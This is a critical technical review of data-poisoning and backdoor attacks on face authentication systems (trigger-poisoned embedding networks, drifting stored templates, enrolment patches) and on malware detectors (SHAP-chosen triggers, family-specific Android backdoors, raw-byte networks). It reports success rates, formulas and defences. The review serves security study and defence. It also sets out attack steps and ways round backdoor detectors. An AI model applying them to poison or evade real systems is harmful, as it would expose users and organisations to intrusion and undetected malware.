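These backdoors fail even where the trigger works, because no builder would deploy a system that rejects more than half of its genuine users. The trigger sometimes worked well. With a hat and 75 training identities, ArcFace matched 86 percent of the trigger pairs, but it still rejected 40 percent of the genuine pairs.

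The poisoning may not be the main cause of the damage. In the hat experiment, ArcFace rejected 98 percent of genuine pairs with five training identities, but only 41 percent with 100. Training a network to tell five people apart does little to preserve the features that distinguish everyone else. The experiment shows that an attacker can't use a small poisoned classifier as an open-set recogniser. It is weaker evidence about a large embedding network trained on thousands of people, with a few false photographs in the training set.

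Voth and colleagues' own method, Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss, changes the network's training objective. One part of the new objective keeps the network's behaviour normal when there is no trigger, and the other produces the malicious match when there is one. This addresses the damage to ordinary performance, but the attacker now needs to control the training code as well as the data.

### An insider who enrols with the trigger

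Le Roux and colleagues found that poisoned training data alone can be enough to compromise a face authentication system. In their main attack, an insider enrols after training while wearing the trigger, and anyone who later wears the same trigger can match the insider's template. This attack is more limited than a master key because the outsider enters as the insider, not as an employee of the attacker's choice. It would still let a group of people share one person's access.

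The team took five embedding networks already trained on MS1MV2, a large collection of web photographs, and trained them further on a poisoned version of it. In the dirty-label attack, they added a trigger to photographs of random people and labeled them all as the same person. With 5 percent of the set poisoned, almost every pair of different people matched when both carried the trigger. This happens because the network has learned to place every face with the trigger in the same small region of the embedding space. The name used as the label has no role after training.

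Poisoning changed ordinary performance little. On a strict test that allows one false match in 10,000, poisoning with a small patch of coloured noise raised MobileFaceNet's rejection rate for genuine pairs from 15.3 to 20.1 percent. Two of the other networks rejected fewer genuine pairs after the same poisoning, so a builder would see no consistent warning sign.

The clean-label version, in which the team added the trigger only to photographs of one person and left the labels correct, was less reliable. The noise patch matched at most 14 percent of pairs on any test set, but a large mask-like pattern reached 100 percent on the one network the team tested it on.

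Le Roux and colleagues also lowered the poisoning ratio for the dirty-label noise patch on MobileFaceNet. The attack still succeeded more than 99 percent of the time at a ratio of 0.0005 but failed almost completely at 0.0001. They attribute this to how often the network processes a poisoned photograph. Each training batch has 1,024 photographs, so a poisoned one appears in about every second batch at a ratio of 0.0005 and about every tenth at 0.0001. The network seems to forget the trigger during the longer gaps.

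These small ratios represent many photographs. In a set the size of MS1MV3, a close relative of the training set used here, a ratio of 0.0005 would mean about 2,600 photographs under one name, when the average person has 55. Chen, Liu and colleagues needed only 57 photographs with glasses in their 2017 experiments on a classifier. A data supplier could carry out the embedding attack, but the attacker's folder would be conspicuously large, so the team recommends limiting the number of photographs per person.

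### From the camera image to the match

Le Roux and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in one network can defeat a complete system. They combined two face detectors, two anti-spoofing networks and the five embedding networks into 20 systems. They tried 15 combinations of trigger and attack, most of which backdoor only one network. The test images were 2,048 live faces and 2,048 fakes, showing 256 people.

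Two of the attacks target the detector. In the landmark attack, the labels on the poisoned training images place the eyes, nose and mouth at positions rotated 30 degrees from the true ones. When a face later carries the trigger, the detector reports rotated landmarks, and the alignment software crops the face crookedly. In the false-face attack, the detector learns to report a face where the image contains only a patterned square. The team poisoned 5 or 10 percent of the detector's training images, depending on the trigger.

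Their measure of success is the survival rate:

survival rate = D × A × M

D is the detector's score on images with the trigger, A is the share of detected faces that the anti-spoofing network accepts, and M is the share of the remaining different-person pairs that match. For the landmark attack on one system, their product is 0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983, or 93.4 percent. The insider must also pass the detection and anti-spoofing checks to enroll, but the formula counts those checks only once, for the outsider's later attempt.

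The table gives the range of survival rates across ten systems for each anti-spoofing network. "Stripes" are a wave pattern laid over the whole face or, for the false face, over a square.

| Backdoored network and trigger | Systems with AENet | Systems with MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, shifted landmarks, stripes | 81.7–93.9% | 0.7–1.6% |
| Detector, false face, stripes | 68.3–72.3% | 72.9–84.1% |
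| Anti-spoofing, stripes | 19.3–91.5% | 18.5–84.9% |
| Anti-spoofing, glasses | 20.0–68.0% | 15.0–54.0% |
| Anti-spoofing, small patch | 0.2–4.9% | 0.4–8.8% |
| Embedding, dirty-label, stripes | 35.9–78.3% | 34.8–68.6% |
| Embedding, dirty-label, small patch | 17.7–19.9% | 19.8–20.8% |

The study's conclusion that one backdoored network is enough holds for only some combinations. The landmark attack has the highest survival rate of any attack with one anti-spoofing network, but its rate is near zero with the other, which accepted only about 2 percent of the crooked faces. The striped false face is the only attack in the table whose survival rate stays above two-thirds in all 20 systems. Its high match rate is unsurprising, since the insider and the outsider present the same square in place of a face.

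It is similarly doubtful how much the backdoor contributes when real faces carry the stripes. In the systems where AENet was poisoned instead, MobileFaceNet had no backdoor but still matched 89.6 percent of different-person pairs when both faces carried the stripes. An untampered AENet accepted 79.4 percent of striped faces. Together with the detector's 94.2 percent, these figures suggest a survival rate of about 67 percent with no poisoning anywhere, compared with 71.3 percent when MobileFaceNet has a backdoor. The estimate is rough because it mixes results from live and fake faces. Still, it suggests that the stripes work on MobileFaceNet mostly by hiding what distinguishes one face from another, so an attacker who could enrol with the stripes on their face might not need to poison anything.

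The small patch gives much clearer evidence of poisoning. The untampered MobileFaceNet matched only 2.9 percent of different-person pairs carrying a similar patch, while the poisoned one matched 97.8 percent. But the anti-spoofing network stopped about four-fifths of the faces with the patch, so the attack's survival rate is only about 20 percent.

The anti-spoofing results are hard to interpret. Tested on their own, the two untampered networks had error rates of 2.8 and 4.5 percent, but in the results for the complete systems they appear to reject 84 to 96 percent of ordinary live faces, which would make the systems useless. The backdoored versions reject between 8 and 33 percent, so the figures for the untampered networks may be acceptance rates printed in the wrong place. In a further test, the team added a face-quality check before AENet, and the survival rate for the small patch rose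 from about 20 to 51 percent. An additional check can only remove faces, so the anti-spoofing stage must have behaved differently in the two tests.

### Poisoning the check for fakes

Le Roux and colleagues poisoned the anti-spoofing networks by adding a trigger to pictures of fake faces and changing their labels from "spoof" to "live", at a poisoning ratio of 10 percent. They tried four triggers, including the glasses from the 2017 classifier experiments. When tested alone, the networks accepted at least 99.9 percent of fakes with the trigger, and their error rates on ordinary images stayed between 2.0 and 5.5 percent.

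Detection and alignment weakened some triggers. In one complete system, AENet still accepted 97.7 percent of fakes with stripes and 86.6 percent with glasses, but only 43.3 percent with the small patch. For a pattern the team optimised pixel by pixel for the network, the rate fell to 7 percent, probably because rotating and resizing the face disrupted the pattern.

The most natural use of these attacks is probably to hold up a printed photograph of a real user with the trigger attached, but the survival rates don't measure how well this would work. They measure whether two different people match when both carry the trigger. With a photograph, the embedding network would compare the user's face with that same user's template, so nobody would have to enrol with the trigger. Success would depend on whether the anti-spoofing network accepts the photograph and whether the face remains recognisable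 under the trigger. A small patch has a poor survival rate, but it might do better on a photograph of the victim because it covers less of the face. Le Roux and colleagues did not measure this and reported no camera test of the poisoned anti-spoofing networks.

### In front of a camera

The researchers tested the detector and embedding attacks with a webcam. For the false-face attack, they printed the trigger on paper, and more than 95 percent of attempts succeeded when the insider and the outsider used the same pattern. The landmark attack was unstable, with the detector flickering between correct and rotated landmarks. The researchers did not calculate a success rate for it.

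For the embedding network, MobileFaceNet, they used a more ordinary trigger, a beige sticky note held next to the face. After poisoning the network with pictures of the note, they photographed ten people nine times over two days. In digital tests, the trigger worked every time. In the photographs, about 70 percent of attempts succeeded when both pictures came from the same day, but only about 20 percent did when they came from different days, which the team attributes to changes in conditions such as lighting. Covering two edges of the note with a hand or drawing a large circle on it could also make the attack fail.

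The lower figure is more relevant to a break-in, since the insider would usually enrol well before the outsider arrives. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, three independent attempts have a 49 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but attempts made minutes apart under the same lights are unlikely to be independent. The experiment used only ten people and one room, so it gives only a rough idea of the real rate. It does show that a success rate of 100 percent on edited images can fall to 20 percent under realistic conditions.

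### A tampered encoder from a supplier

Builders who lack labelled photographs can start from a self-supervised encoder, a network that learns to turn faces into embeddings from unlabelled pictures. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) studies an attacker who supplies such an encoder. The attacker takes a clean encoder and trains it further on 24,939 face images, with ten reference pictures of the type of face that triggered inputs should resemble. The customer then trains a small classifier on top of the finished encoder. Because the customer's labelled data is clean, the attack has no poisoning ratio in the usual sense.

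The triggers are changes to the face that might pass as natural: thicker eyebrows, red lips, glasses or a beard, all added by software. The training objective pulls the embeddings of faces with the trigger towards the reference pictures and keeps those of ordinary faces close to what the clean encoder produces. The new element is a further term that the attacker minimises,

s(f′(T(x) + Δ), f′(T(x)))

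where f′ is the tampered encoder, T(x) is a face with the trigger, Δ is random noise and s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. Some defences add noise to an input and treat an embedding that barely moves as a sign of a backdoor. The extra term makes the embedding move. Without it, one such defence cut the attack's success rate from 99.65 to 1.20 percent. With it, the success rate stayed at 99.82 percent.

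Chen, Yin and colleagues tested the encoder on classifying race, emotion and age. The attack succeeded between 97 and nearly 100 percent of the time with the eyebrow trigger, and 82 percent of the time with the beard. Accuracy on ordinary faces barely changed for encoders trained on one dataset, but fell by as much as 6 percentage points for those trained on another.

None of these tasks is identity verification. The closest was a search of a gallery for the face most similar to a query. The trigger raised the share of queries whose top result belonged to the attacker's chosen demographic group from 12 percent with the clean encoder to 56 percent, but this measures matches to a group rather than to one enrolled person. Even the clean encoder ranked the right person first only 51 percent of the time in an experiment with about 90 people, which is far too unreliable for controlling access.

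The team simulated poor image quality rather than testing the triggers in front of a camera. The attack still worked under mild blur and random noise but lost much of its effect under stronger blur or JPEG compression. Real make-up or a false beard would also look different across cameras and angles, and it is unknown how well the backdoor would respond to them.

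## Experiments on poisoning a stored face template

Some face authentication systems add images from accepted logins to a user's template, to keep up with ageing, beards and changes in lighting. This leaves them open to poisoning even if the network itself has not been poisoned. Each accepted login becomes a training example that the system labels itself, on the assumption that anyone who passes the threshold is the user.

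Some systems require a PIN or other proof of identity before they update a stored face template. Lovisotto and colleagues studied unsupervised updating, in which a matching face is enough to trigger an update.

### How a template drifts

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, believed they were the first to describe this weakness. Their system stores one template per user, the average c of n images, each turned into a list of numbers. If a new image x is within a distance r of the template, the system accepts it and updates the average:

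c′ = c + (x − c) ÷ n

The attacker submits crafted faces on the straight line from the victim's template to the attacker's own face, each as far along the line as r allows.

In a made-up two-dimensional example, the template averages ten images and lies at (0, 0), r is 2, and the attacker's face lies at (3, 4), which is 5 away from the template. The system rejects the attacker, who then submits a crafted face at (1.2, 1.6), exactly 2 away from the template. The system accepts this face and moves the template a tenth of the way towards it, to (0.12, 0.16). The next crafted face can then lie at (1.32, 1.76), which moves the template to (0.24, 0.32). After 15 injections, the template has reached (1.8, 2.4), which is 2 away from the attacker's own face, so the attacker can log in without any disguise.

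By then the victim has probably noticed a problem, because the system has rejected their usual face since the eleventh injection. At that point the template was 2.2 away from the victim's usual face, which still lies at (0, 0). With a single averaged template, the system can accept both people only if their faces are no more than 2r apart.

The number of injections depends on the update rule. The example keeps n at 10, so old images gradually lose their influence. If n grows by one with every update, each injection moves the template less than the one before, and the attacker needs 37 injections instead of 15. Written in terms of r, Biggio and colleagues' lower bounds for moving the template a distance m are

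n × m ÷ r (n fixed) and n × (e^(m/r) − 1) (n growing)

The first bound grows in proportion to the distance and the second grows exponentially, so an attacker can more quickly poison the rule that adapts faster to changes in the user's face, such as a new beard.

Other systems keep every accepted image and compare a new face with the nearest one. In the example, two injections, at (1.2, 1.6) and (2.4, 3.2), would be enough against such a system, and it would still accept the victim.

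### The first experiments

Biggio and colleagues simulated the attack with 2,400 webcam photographs of 40 people, testing all 1,560 possible pairs of attacker and victim. The system had a login threshold that let in about 1 percent of impostors and a stricter threshold for updating the template. With n fixed at 10, five crafted faces raised the attacker's chance of acceptance from 1 percent to between 10 and 20 percent and barely affected the victim's logins. Ten crafted faces raised it to nearly 50 percent for most victims, but the system then rejected many of the victims' own login attempts. Most attackers needed 10 to 20 crafted faces to replace the template completely. Starting with five enrolment images instead of ten halved that number.

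These results are for a worst case, in which the attacker knew the victim's template and both thresholds, and the victim did not log in during the attack. The recogniser was also poor, rejecting several users more than half the time before any attack.

*Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to several templates per user, other matching methods and attackers who know less. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) gives an example of an attacker who has only a similar picture of the victim, perhaps from a social network. This attacker needed 14 fake faces to replace a template of five images, more than an attacker with full knowledge did.

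These early attacks are less useful to an attacker because the system starts rejecting the victim. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, the 2013 system rejected more than 40 percent of the victim's attempts after five injections and more than 90 percent after ten. Someone whose phone stops recognising them is likely to enrol again, which would delete the poisoned template.

*Fishy Faces* (Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to a modern network by adding one crafted image to the training data of a classifier that works on FaceNet embeddings. Lovisotto and colleagues object that an attacker who can get any image past a system's check for fakes does not need poisoning, because the attacker could show the system a picture of the victim instead.

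### Changing the template with coloured glasses

The attacker in Lovisotto and colleagues' study can only stand in front of the camera, and changes his or her appearance with coloured glasses. Software chooses the colours of the frames by minimising

‖f(x + δ) − f(y)‖

where x is a photograph of the attacker, y is one picture of the victim, f gives a face's embedding, and δ is a change of colour confined to the glasses. Further terms favour smooth patterns and colours that a printer can reproduce. The intermediate results of this calculation are glasses that move the attacker's embedding only part of the way towards the victim's, and the attacker wears one pair after another.

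The attacker doesn't know the system's threshold, and the system may allow only a few failed attempts. Apple devices, for instance, require the passcode after five failed matches. Lovisotto and colleagues' attacker therefore practices on other people's faces to learn how strong the glasses usually have to be. Glasses chosen this way passed between 79 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the network.

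The team took 400 people from the VGGFace2 dataset, split them evenly into attackers and victims, and drew 1,000 attacker-victim pairs at random. Each victim enrolled with ten images. The system added every accepted image to the template and never discarded any. An attack counted as a success once the system accepted at least half of the photographs showing the attacker without glasses. The table shows the share of successful attacks after one, three and ten injections when the attacker knows the network. A one-class SVM is a classifier that learns a boundary around the stored images.

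| Network | Average of stored images | Nearest stored image | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 1 / 9 / 77% | 40 / 93 / 95% | 6 / 35 / 81% |
| VGG16 | 4 / 19 / 85% | 61 / 98 / 100% | 9 / 42 / 94% |
| ResNet-50 | 2 / 20 / 97% | 38 / 95 / 96% | 9 / 54 / 87% |

The team repeated the tests with systems that give recent images more weight. After ten injections, the success rate was at least 71 percent in every version. With an average template, the extra weight raised the success rate after three injections from 9–20 percent to 55–86 percent. Biggio and colleagues had found the same trade-off between adapting to new images and resisting poisoning.

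Unlike in the earlier experiments, the system still accepted the victim almost as often as before, and its chance of accepting a third person rose only slightly, mainly with the SVM. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of enrolment images and the rule that old images stay in the template. The distances between embeddings probably help too. FaceNet tends to place strangers' embeddings about 1.4 apart, and the threshold for the average template was 0.96, so a template halfway between attacker and victim is close enough to both.

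The experiments used stored photographs, onto which software drew the glasses. Nobody wore a printed pair in front of a camera, and the simulated system did not check for fakes. Le Roux and colleagues' sticky-note trigger, which always worked in edited images, mostly failed when the two camera photographs came from different days. The template attack may be even more sensitive to such changes, because glasses that move the embedding too little or too far from the attacker's own face are less useful as an intermediate step.

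### When the attacker does not know the network

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested attackers who design the glasses on a surrogate model. The success rate after ten injections fell to between 5 and 30 percent, averaging about 14 percent. For 85 percent of attacker-victim pairs, the attack failed because the system never accepted any of the glasses. Only about 2 percent failed because ten injections were too few. An attacker who gets one pair of glasses accepted will therefore usually succeed.

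The team fitted the rule for choosing glasses on the target system itself, which assumes that the attacker can test other people's faces on it without any penalty for failure. This is plausible for someone who owns the same model of phone, but much less so for a company's entrance gate, where the 14 percent figure may be too high.

### Telling an attack from a new beard

*Adversarial biometric recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015) presented an earlier defence, which *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) also explains. If the template has moved more than a set distance over the last k updates, the system restores the old one. In Russu's example, this stopped the attack after four injections. In the two-dimensional example above, the template moves 0.8 in four updates, so a limit of 0.6 would catch the attack. But if the attacker moves the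 template only half as far each time, it moves 0.4 in four updates, and the attack goes undetected but needs 30 injections instead of 15.

Lovisotto and colleagues point out that a beard also moves a person's images steadily to one side, and that the earlier work had not measured how many genuine updates such a rule would reject. Their own detector looks at direction. For each update it takes the difference Δ between the user's current average and the new image, and compares it with the difference for the update before:

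cos θ = (Δ₁ · Δ₂) ÷ (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖)

Poisoned samples all move the template towards the attacker, so the cosine similarity between the directions of these changes is high. The detector raises an alarm when the similarity passes a threshold, and the system removes the suspect images.

To measure how often the detector flagged genuine updates, the team ran it on more than 1.1 million of them, grouped by changes in age, pose, facial hair and glasses. They set the threshold so that the detector missed poisoned pairs at the same rate as it flagged genuine ones. That error rate was 5.4 to 7.9 percent overall, but 11.3 to 14.6 percent for people who had put on glasses or sunglasses. With an average template, the detector caught over 99 percent of attacks at the second injection, when the system still accepted fewer than 6 percent of the attacker's undisguised photographs.

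The 7.7 percent false alarm rate for FaceNet is high for a phone that people unlock many times a day. If the errors were independent, 20 genuine comparisons would produce at least one false alarm about 80 percent of the time. A false alarm does not necessarily lock the user out, but it discards useful updates, most often for users who have just started wearing glasses.

The detector also needs two updates before it can compare anything, which is too late when a single injection is enough. In systems that match against the nearest stored image, one was enough in 38 to 61 percent of cases. The attacker's first undisguised login would probably set off the alarm, since it would shift the template in the same direction as the injection, but the system would already have let the attacker in. Lovisotto and colleagues also tested unbroken runs of poisoned samples. On a phone in daily use, however,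 the owner's logins would fall between the attacker's, so the detector would often compare a poisoned sample with a genuine one.

### A crafted face at enrolment

An insider can enrol a crafted face from the start instead of shifting a stored template gradually. In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) had insiders enrol while wearing a printed patch, mostly over the eyes. Anyone who later wears the same patch can pass as the insider. In a similar attack, the insider enrols with a trigger that the embedding network has learned from poisoned training data, but the patch attack leaves the network unaltered.

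The patch works because face recognisers rely heavily on a small part of the face. When the team covered the eyes and nose in pictures of two different people, the embeddings became much more alike. The patch covers these features and gives every wearer the same artificial ones. The attacker calculates it on a surrogate model with about 50 photographs of strangers and needs no pictures of the people who will wear the patch. An earlier enrolment attack, which blended the features of known attackers into one face, lost nearly all its effect when it blended ten attackers.

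Patches made with one network and celebrity photographs matched between 92 and 100 percent of faces on five other networks, compared with less than 1 percent for faces without a patch. Patches made from other photograph collections matched fewer faces, 52 percent in the worst case. The attack is far easier when the attacker controls both sides of the comparison. When the team made patches meant to match an insider who had enrolled with a bare face, they succeeded 0.2 percent of the time on one network and test set, against 98 percent for the enrolment attack.

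Five volunteers then wore printed patches made for five insiders, giving 25 attempts per system. With commercial face recognition services, and with the insider also enrolled from a photograph taken in the patch, the attempts succeeded as follows:

| Service | Successful attempts out of 25 |
|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 24 |
| Face++ | 24 |
| Alibaba | 14 |
| Tencent | 8 |
| Huawei | 2 |

The team also tried three access devices that check for fakes. The patch succeeded in all 25 attempts on the first device, 13 of 25 on the second and 5 of 25 on the third. (The study also gives the second result as 42 percent, but 13 of 25 is 52 percent.) Attackers who added an ordinary face mask succeeded every time on all three. The devices are said to recognise people in masks, and the mask hid most of the face that the patch had left visible.

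This is stronger physical evidence than exists for the drifting template, but each attacker could adjust the patch up to three times, and 25 attempts with ten people give only rough rates. The study compares the patch with bare faces, so it is hard to tell how much of the success comes from the calculated pattern and how much from simply covering the eyes. The attack also fails if someone supervising enrolment asks the insider to take the patch off, though users in Chen, Shen and colleagues' survey reported that such supervision was rare.

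### Is poisoning the training data realistic?

Chen, Shen and colleagues present their attack as the practical alternative to poisoning a network's training data, which they call far from feasible because outsiders rarely have access to that data. They did not test this claim, but it is convincing in the case of an intruder who wants to get past one particular door. The intruder usually doesn't know which network the door uses or where its training photographs came from, and would have to act before the manufacturer trained it. Le Roux and colleagues' results also support the claim, since their poisoned embedding network needed the equivalent of some 2,600 photographs under one name.

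The claim is too broad. Many developers train on pictures from the open web, and Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could take over the web addresses of several percent of the images in some older face datasets. An employee who collects photographs or a company that sells trained networks already has access. Such an attacker may also be content to weaken any system that uses the data, without choosing a target in advance. The enrolment attack also has a drawback, because every intruder enters under the name of the insider who helped.

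### Which products update their templates

Apple has described automatic updating for Face ID since its *FaceID Security Guide* of 2017. The update after a successful match, which needs no passcode, is the one that resembles the experiments. But Face ID discards the added data after a limited number of matches, whereas Lovisotto and colleagues' system kept it permanently. Apple does not say how many matches that is, what quality an image must have, or whether one temporary addition can help the next one pass. These details would largely determine whether a template could drift all the way to another person. Face ID uses infrared images and a depth map, according to Apple's *Biometric security*, and colours printed on glasses may have little effect on either. According to the same document, Optic ID, the iris scanner in the Vision Pro headset, updates the enrolled template after every successful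 login, and Touch ID keeps extending its map of a fingerprint.

Pocket-lint reported that after a software update, Google's Pixel 4 would also "occasionally" use images from unlocking to improve its face model. A 2024 version of Google's help page *Unlock your Pixel phone with your face* describes the same practice for the Pixel 4 and for the Pixel 7 and later models, but doesn't give a threshold or a limit on how long the changes last.

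Windows Hello lets users decide whether to add another template by choosing "Improve Recognition", according to Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips*. Lovisotto and colleagues note that Windows Hello requires the PIN or password first, so a matching face alone would not be enough to poison the stored template. Chen, Shen and colleagues describe users of the access devices in the 2024 study replacing their own pictures through an app, but they don't describe any automatic updating from logins.

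## Experiments on malware classifiers

An outsider can get data into a malware detector's training set far more easily than into a private collection of faces, but the antivirus scanners that supply the labels will usually detect submitted malware. Severi and colleagues avoid this problem by poisoning the detector with correctly labelled harmless files.

The attacker takes harmless programs, sets a few of their features to chosen values, and submits them to a file-sharing service. Detectors trained on these files learn to treat this combination of values as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then gives malware the same values before releasing it.

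### Choosing the trigger

The attacker has to decide which features to change and which values to give them. Severi and colleagues based both choices on SHAP, a method that explains a model's decision by dividing it among the features. For a file x with M features,

log-odds that x is malware = φ₀ + φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … + φ_M(x)

where φ₀ is a starting value that is the same for every file and φⱼ(x) is the SHAP value of feature j. A positive SHAP value pushes the decision towards "malware" and a negative one towards "harmless". In a made-up example with φ₀ = 0, a valid signing certificate contributes −2.1, an odd file structure +1.5 and the file's size −0.4. The total is −1.0, which corresponds to a 27 percent probability of malware.

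For the strongest effect, the attacker picks the features with the largest total SHAP values, ignoring the sign, and chooses a value for each one separately. A rare value gives the attacker a lot of influence. If only ten of 600,000 training files have a certain value and the attacker adds it to 6,000 harmless files, nearly every training file with that value will be harmless. Common values that barely affect the detector's decisions can also work, because values that are common separately may never occur together. When the values were chosen separately, the combination usually matched no real file once it included three or four features.

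Such poisoned files can be detected because they differ from the rest of the training set. To make them blend in, the attacker picks the feature that most strongly indicates harmless software, and a common value of that feature that also indicates it. The attacker then sets aside all files without that value and repeats the process on the remaining files. Every combination found this way exists in real software. Hundreds or thousands of files shared the resulting trigger, even when it had as many as 32 features.

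### Results on Windows programs

Severi and colleagues tested the attack on the original EMBER benchmark, which describes each Windows program by 2,351 features. The training set had 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious. The main target was LightGBM, a detector that combines many small decision trees. The table shows the percentage of malware with the trigger that the poisoned detector still caught when the trigger used common values chosen separately.

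| Poisoned files | Poisoning ratio | 4 features | 8 features | 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.25% | 65.9% | 30.9% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.5% | 55.9% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 6,000 | 1% | 40.3% | 2.8% | 0.02% |
| 12,000 | 2% | 20.1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |

With eight features and 6,000 poisoned files, the attack success rate was about 97 percent. Even with 1,500 files, the detector caught less than half of the triggered malware. Accuracy on ordinary files stayed at about 98.6 percent. The blended trigger was almost as effective with 16 features but weaker with eight, where the detector still caught 24 percent of the malware after 6,000 poisoned files.

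Some of this success may not come from poisoning. A trigger made of values typical of harmless software could also help malware get past an unpoisoned detector, which would make it an ordinary evasion attack. Severi and colleagues counted only malware that the unpoisoned detector had recognised, but they apparently checked this before adding the trigger. For the short triggers, detection falls steadily as the number of poisoned files rises, which is good evidence that the poisoning matters.

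The evidence is less clear for the neural network they tested on the same data. With a blended trigger of 32 features, the network caught about 5 percent of triggered malware, whether the team added 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 poisoned files. With 16 separately chosen common values, more poisoning weakened the attack, with detection rising from 21 to 54 percent over the same range. The size of the trigger mattered more than the number of poisoned files. At a poisoning ratio of 1 percent, a blended trigger of 128 features reduced detection to under 1 percent.

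### What real files allow

These results assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in the harmless training files. But 2,316 of the 2,351 features come from hashing, which turns properties such as text strings into scrambled counts that are very hard to control. Severi and colleagues excluded these features and others that depend on one another, leaving 17, including the file's size and the number of web addresses in it.

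The attack became much weaker, especially with a trigger designed to blend in. The table gives results for LightGBM at a poisoning ratio of 1 percent.

| Features the attacker can change | What the attacker knows | Trigger | Triggered malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 16 | The detector and its data | Blended | 0.06% |
| Any 16 | A surrogate model only | Blended | about 18% |
| The 17 editable ones | The detector and its data | Separate common values | 56% |
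| The 17 editable ones | The detector and its data | Blended | 83% |
| The 17 editable ones | The detector's answers to queries | Separate common values | 45% |
| The 17 editable ones | A surrogate model only | Best surrogate method | 55% |
| The 17 editable ones | A surrogate and a fifth of the data | Blended | about 89% |

The figures for 17 features come from different sets of runs and don't fully agree. An attacker who can only query the detector appears to do better than one who knows everything about it, although Severi and colleagues describe the querying attacker as slightly weaker. Differences of about ten percentage points between these rows therefore mean little. The much larger loss from using editable features and a blended trigger is probably real. The attacker in the last row, who most resembles a cautious outsider, would need a poisoning ratio of 4 percent, or 24,000 files,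 to lower detection to about 60 percent.

Severi and colleagues also edited real programs, 100 harmless and 100 malicious, and ran them in a test environment. For the LightGBM trigger, 75 of the harmless files could be edited, and all 75 still counted as harmless. Only 47 of the malicious files could be edited and still behaved maliciously. Most failures occurred because the file was already larger than the size the trigger required. This is a limited obstacle, since attackers can choose files that work or write their own program to fit the trigger.

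The number of files needed is a bigger obstacle. In a commercial training set, a poisoning ratio of 1 percent would mean at least 100,000 poisoned files. Attackers can generate files automatically, but a sudden influx of that many might attract attention.

### PDF files and Android apps

The attack also works on other file types. Severi and colleagues poisoned a random forest, another detector built from decision trees, trained on a dataset of 10,000 PDF documents. With a trigger of 30 features and a poisoning ratio of 1.5 percent, the poisoned detector caught 21 percent of triggered malicious documents on average. The results varied widely at lower ratios, probably because the dataset was small.

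Android apps were harder to attack. The detector was a linear model with more than 545,000 yes-or-no features, trained on 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps. To avoid breaking an app, the attacker could only add entries to its list of required hardware and permissions. A 30-feature trigger designed on a surrogate model reduced detection to 43 percent at a poisoning ratio of 2 percent.

### A backdoor for one malware family

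A trigger that protects any malware makes the backdoor easier to find. Malware authors also have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jigsaw Puzzle*. The paper's backdoor is meant to activate only when the trigger appears together with traits that the malware author's own programs already share.

Their trigger is a list m of features to add to an Android app. They choose it by minimising

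λ₁·L(target family → harmless) + λ₂·L(other malware → malicious) + λ₃·L(harmless apps → harmless) + λ₄·‖m‖₁

where each L measures how far the detector is from giving the stated answer when the apps carry the trigger. The last term penalises long triggers, and the λs set the importance of each aim. The right trigger depends on the poisoned detector, while the poisoned detector depends on the trigger. The team therefore trained a local model and alternated between improving the trigger and retraining the model. Afterwards they discarded the model and used only the trigger and the poisoned apps.

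The experiment used 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, including malware from 400 families, and a neural network with 10,000 features. The attacker added the trigger only to harmless apps and left their labels correct. The poisoning ratio was 0.1 percent, which is about 100 apps. The team tried ten families chosen at random. These five show the range of results:

| Target family | Apps in the family | Triggered apps of that family that passed | Other triggered malware that passed |
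|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 48 | 98% | 23% |
| Cussul | 117 | 92% | 66% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95% | 50% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 93% | 9% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74% | 12% |

The backdoor is much more selective for some families than for others. Leadbolt's trigger alone does little to help other malware evade detection, so it doesn't simply make any app look harmless. Cussul and Tencentprotect are hard to protect selectively because they share many features with other malware. Airpush apps usually have many malicious features that a short trigger can't outweigh. When Yang and colleagues gave more weight to protecting Airpush, the attack's success rate for that family rose to 91 percent, but 42 percent of other malware carrying the trigger also evaded detection.

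The attack could work with only partial knowledge of the detector. With a tenth of the training data, the attacker succeeded with 95 percent of Mobisec apps and 75 percent of Leadbolt apps, but only 49 percent of Tencentprotect apps. Designing the trigger on a network of a different size from the detector's made little difference. The backdoor also worked when the detector had learned from untampered, correctly labelled examples of the target family. With two-thirds of the family's apps in the training set, at least 88 percent of the family's apps with the trigger got past the detector.

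Yang and colleagues then built the trigger from code in harmless apps. This code often added other features too. They found suitable code for 2,171 of the 10,000 features. Success fell to 93 percent for Mobisec, 92 percent for Tencentprotect and 79 percent for Leadbolt, much smaller losses than Severi and colleagues saw with Windows programs. Android features are easier to add individually, and the attacker could use far more than 17 of them. But the team split the apps at random instead of by date, so the test does not show how well a trigger would work on malware that has changed since the detector was trained.

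### Networks that read raw bytes

Some detectors learn which patterns matter directly from a program's bytes instead of using a prepared list of features, so an attacker can't simply set a feature to a chosen value. D’Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023) tested two such networks, MalConv and AvastNet, in *Lookin’ Out My Backdoor!*. They trained both on 500,000 files, including malware from 2015 to 2017, and then updated them with about 64,000 more, including malware from 2018. The attacker poisoned only the update data.

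The first attack added a trigger, a fixed random sequence of bytes, to harmless files without changing their labels. It failed on MalConv. Even with 30 percent of the update poisoned and a 2,000-byte trigger, only 8.5 percent of malware containing the trigger evaded detection, compared with about 4 percent of the test malware after an unpoisoned update. AvastNet was more vulnerable. The best success rate was 39 percent, with 5 percent of the update poisoned, and poisoning more of it did not improve the result.

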